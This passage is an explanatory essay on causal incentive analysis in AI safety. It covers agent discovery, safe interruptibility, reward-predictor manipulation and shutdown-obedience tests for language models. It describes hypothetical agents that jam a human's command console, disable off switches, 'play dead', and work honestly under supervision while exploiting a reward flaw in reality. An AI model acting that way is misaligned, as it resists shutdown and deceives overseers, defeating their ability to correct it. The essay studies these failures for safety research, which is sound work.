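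This matters if the next state is the human's command. With enough experience, the robot rewarded for running learns that jamming the console is worth more (10) than explaining its task (9) or doing nothing (8.2), so it jams the console. An overseer whose diagram showed only the look-up step as the agent would conclude that the robot had no incentive to influence the command.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose to settle such questions by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so going right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of getting it. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead,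 and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts going left. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't behave differently if somebody widened the pipe.

An experimenter applies this idea to a diagram by changing how one variable depends on its causes, keeping everything else fixed and letting the system adapt. If the system's decision rule changes, the experimenter cuts off that variable's effects and repeats the test. The variable is a utility if the system still adapts, because the system then cares about it for its own sake. Otherwise, the system cared about it only as a means to something else, as the mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese.

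If we rewired the console so that jamming had no effect and then retrained the robot, the estimate for jamming would fall from 10 to 8.2, and the robot would start explaining its task instead of jamming. Its original behaviour depended on how jamming affected the command, so this influence was more than a side effect.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar learner, which their method identifies as two agents. The objective of the "critic" is to estimate rewards accurately, and the objective of the "actor" is to choose the action with the highest estimate. Because the diagram has two agents, the single-agent test for control incentives doesn't apply to it. If we leave out the internal parts and draw the system as one agent, the test applies and finds the incentive.

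The method provably recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes. It can fail when two agents share a utility function. In a CIRL assistance game, for example, it attributes the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent.

The choice of variables also affects the result. If the diagram omits the real utility, the method labels the utility's causes as utilities. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can find an agent in one model but not in another that is essentially the same, depending on whether the model has separate variables for how things work. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that doesn't need these variables. Carey also thinks the effect of variable choice needs further research.

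Kenton and colleagues found a further problem with a proposal by Everitt and colleagues for stopping a recommender system from manipulating its users' opinions. The proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the diagram, no path to the reward runs through the user's later opinions, so the system has no incentive to change them. But if the designers built the predictor from past data, its predictions depend on how users react to recommendations. The system then adapts to those reactions, even though the diagram hasn't changed.

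The same could happen to a robot whose reward uses a prediction of the human's command instead of the command itself. If the robot jams the console and its designers retrain the predictor on the resulting logs, the predictor learns to always predict "carry on", so jamming raises the robot's later rewards. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical tests only if how each non-decision variable works doesn't depend on how other variables work. Designers can often check this by tracing where their reward model's data comes from.

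### What a learning algorithm optimises

An incentive describes the optimal policies in a particular model, which may not be the model the agent uses. The faulty value-learning robot ignored commands because its own model was wrong. A learning algorithm can also settle on a policy that isn't optimal in its real environment, even with unlimited experience.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied learners whose overseers sometimes temporarily replace their policy with another. Langlois and Everitt explain in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) that the 2016 work showed that Q-learning ignores such interruptions. A related algorithm, Sarsa, takes them into account, but a modified version called Safe Sarsa doesn't.

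Langlois and Everitt extended this to any situation where the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose. They compared four algorithms, which differ in what they assume about the next action:

- **Q-learning** assumes the agent will take the best available action.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes the agent will take an action chosen by its own policy.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action actually carried out, including any override.
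- **Evolution strategies** make no such assumption, and search for the policy with the highest total reward.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching its goal, but half the time a human stops it on the way and it gets 0. It can disable the off switch first, which lowers its reward for reaching the goal to 9. Leaving the switch alone is worth 5 on average. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learn this and disable the switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value leaving the switch alone at 10, as if nobody would ever stop the robot, so they don't disable it.

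However, this works only if the training data record the human's intervention as a different action. If the data record that the robot chose "go" and then didn't move, Q-learning counts the failure to move against "go" and values "go" at 5. The robot then disables the switch. With the same algorithm and the same human, whether the robot disables the switch therefore depends on how the designers record an interruption.

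Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in three small environments. In the first, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent disabled its off switch. In the second, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later actions random. In the third, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and the reward for both had a flaw it could exploit. Doing the task as intended gave a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gave 1 and 3. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first checked its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent received −3.

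| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour under the supervisor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits the flaw in both settings and gets caught | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Works honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |

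Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms with the lowest reward may be best here, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. But the algorithms that ignore overrides also fail to protect themselves from the whisky's effects. A designer who wants an agent that avoids damage and still accepts interruptions has to decide which events to record as overrides.

These results concern simple learners in tiny environments, where a human overrides the agent and the agent never decides to stop. A robot trained this way may leave its off switch alone but ignore a spoken command to stop. Carey and Everitt later classified interruptibility as a form of utility indifference and studied the conditions for safe shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* points out that how we treat interventions matters during training, but not once the policy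 is fixed.

To apply the incentive tests, designers need a diagram of the problem the algorithm solves, which may differ from the real environment. For Q-learning with correctly recorded overrides, that diagram contains no overrides. An overseer who analysed only the real environment would wrongly expect the agent to disable its switch.

### Testing trained language models

Incentive analysis is harder to apply to a trained language model. Most reinforcement learning policies don't change after training, so Kenton and colleagues don't count them as agents. They do count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. By this standard, a language model with fixed weights isn't an agent either, even if training gave it goal-directed behaviour.

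But obedience is a property of behaviour, so we can estimate it without knowing the model's goals. A tester could save a model's state partway through a task, including the conversation, the files and the random seed, and make two copies. One copy receives "shut down" and the other "carry on", at the same point and from the same sender. The tester then checks whether each copy has stopped, along with any processes it started. The proportion of "shut down" copies that stop, over many tasks, estimates obedience.

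A tester can put software through almost exactly the same case twice, which nobody can do with a person or a physical robot. The test runs two copies of a program with the same random seed and changes only the shutdown command, so any difference in behaviour is due to the command. A program that ignored the command and tossed a simulated coin would do the same thing in both copies, because the seed fixes the result of the toss. The comparison is less exact if the task involves live websites or people, whose behaviour the tester can't reset.

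In ordinary use, a shutdown command may come with complaints or error messages, and the model might be responding to those rather than to the command. The tester should therefore keep the surrounding text the same and change only the command.

Thorstad discusses experiments from 2025 onwards in which compliance varied between models and with the clarity of the instructions. These results don't establish a response incentive, because a trained model is one policy, probably not an optimal one, and we may not know which objective best describes it. The model might stop because its training examples included many polite refusals to continue, or carry on because it misunderstood the instruction.

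To learn about incentives, we would have to experiment on the training process, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. For example, we could retrain the system with commands chosen at random, so that they carry no information about the task. A system that obeyed only because commands were evidence of harm would then have no reason to obey, while one with a large enough penalty for disobedience would keep obeying. Both might have performed equally well in the original test. For a large model, this experiment would take far more compute than comparing two copies.

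A behavioural test also covers only the situations tested. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* examines how far good behaviour carries over to slightly different settings. For language models, it proves a limit on how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as the inputs change. For near-optimal agents that shut down within a certain expected time, it proves that a small enough change to the environment adds less than one step to that time. The second result excludes agents that "play dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown but can be left. If an environment allows this, even a tiny change can produce an agent that never shuts down. The paper also warns that tests can't guarantee safety if the policy can distinguish testing from real use with certainty.

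### Is the method worth using?

Carey thinks the causal approach has succeeded in describing and organising safety problems. For example, Farquhar and colleagues used instrumental control incentives to show that several apparently separate problems, such as manipulating users and tampering with training data, have the same structure. Carey considers the practical results only a partial success. Researchers have applied path-specific objectives to a toy recommender system, and a behavioural version of control incentives to language models, but he counts relatively few such attempts.

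Designers often lack the causal knowledge they need. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, they must know either how the system models its influence on users or how users' preferences would develop without it. Most leading systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure, so designers might be able to get this knowledge from the agent. Carey is cautious about relying on this because real systems can't cope with every change, and what they know may be spread across millions of weights that are hard to interpret. The theorem also covers only what would happen after an intervention, while incentives involve comparing what happened with what would have happened in the same case.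 Even if designers could use this knowledge to remove a bad incentive, the safer system might perform worse.

Carey also notes that some situations don't fit a fixed graph, because the relevant variables and their order depend on what happens. Other safety questions have little to do with incentives. For example, a system might be unable to explain its decisions even if it would benefit from doing so.

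I think the method is still worth using, mainly for its negative results. Suppose a company trains a model only on how well it completes tasks, and a diagram of the training process rules out a response incentive on the shutdown command. The model might still obey every command in testing. But some policy that ignores commands would earn just as much reward, so further training could remove the model's obedience without lowering its score. If the diagram shows the right agent and the right source of reward, the company would know before training to add obedience to the training objective, or to repeat its shutdown tests after each round of training.
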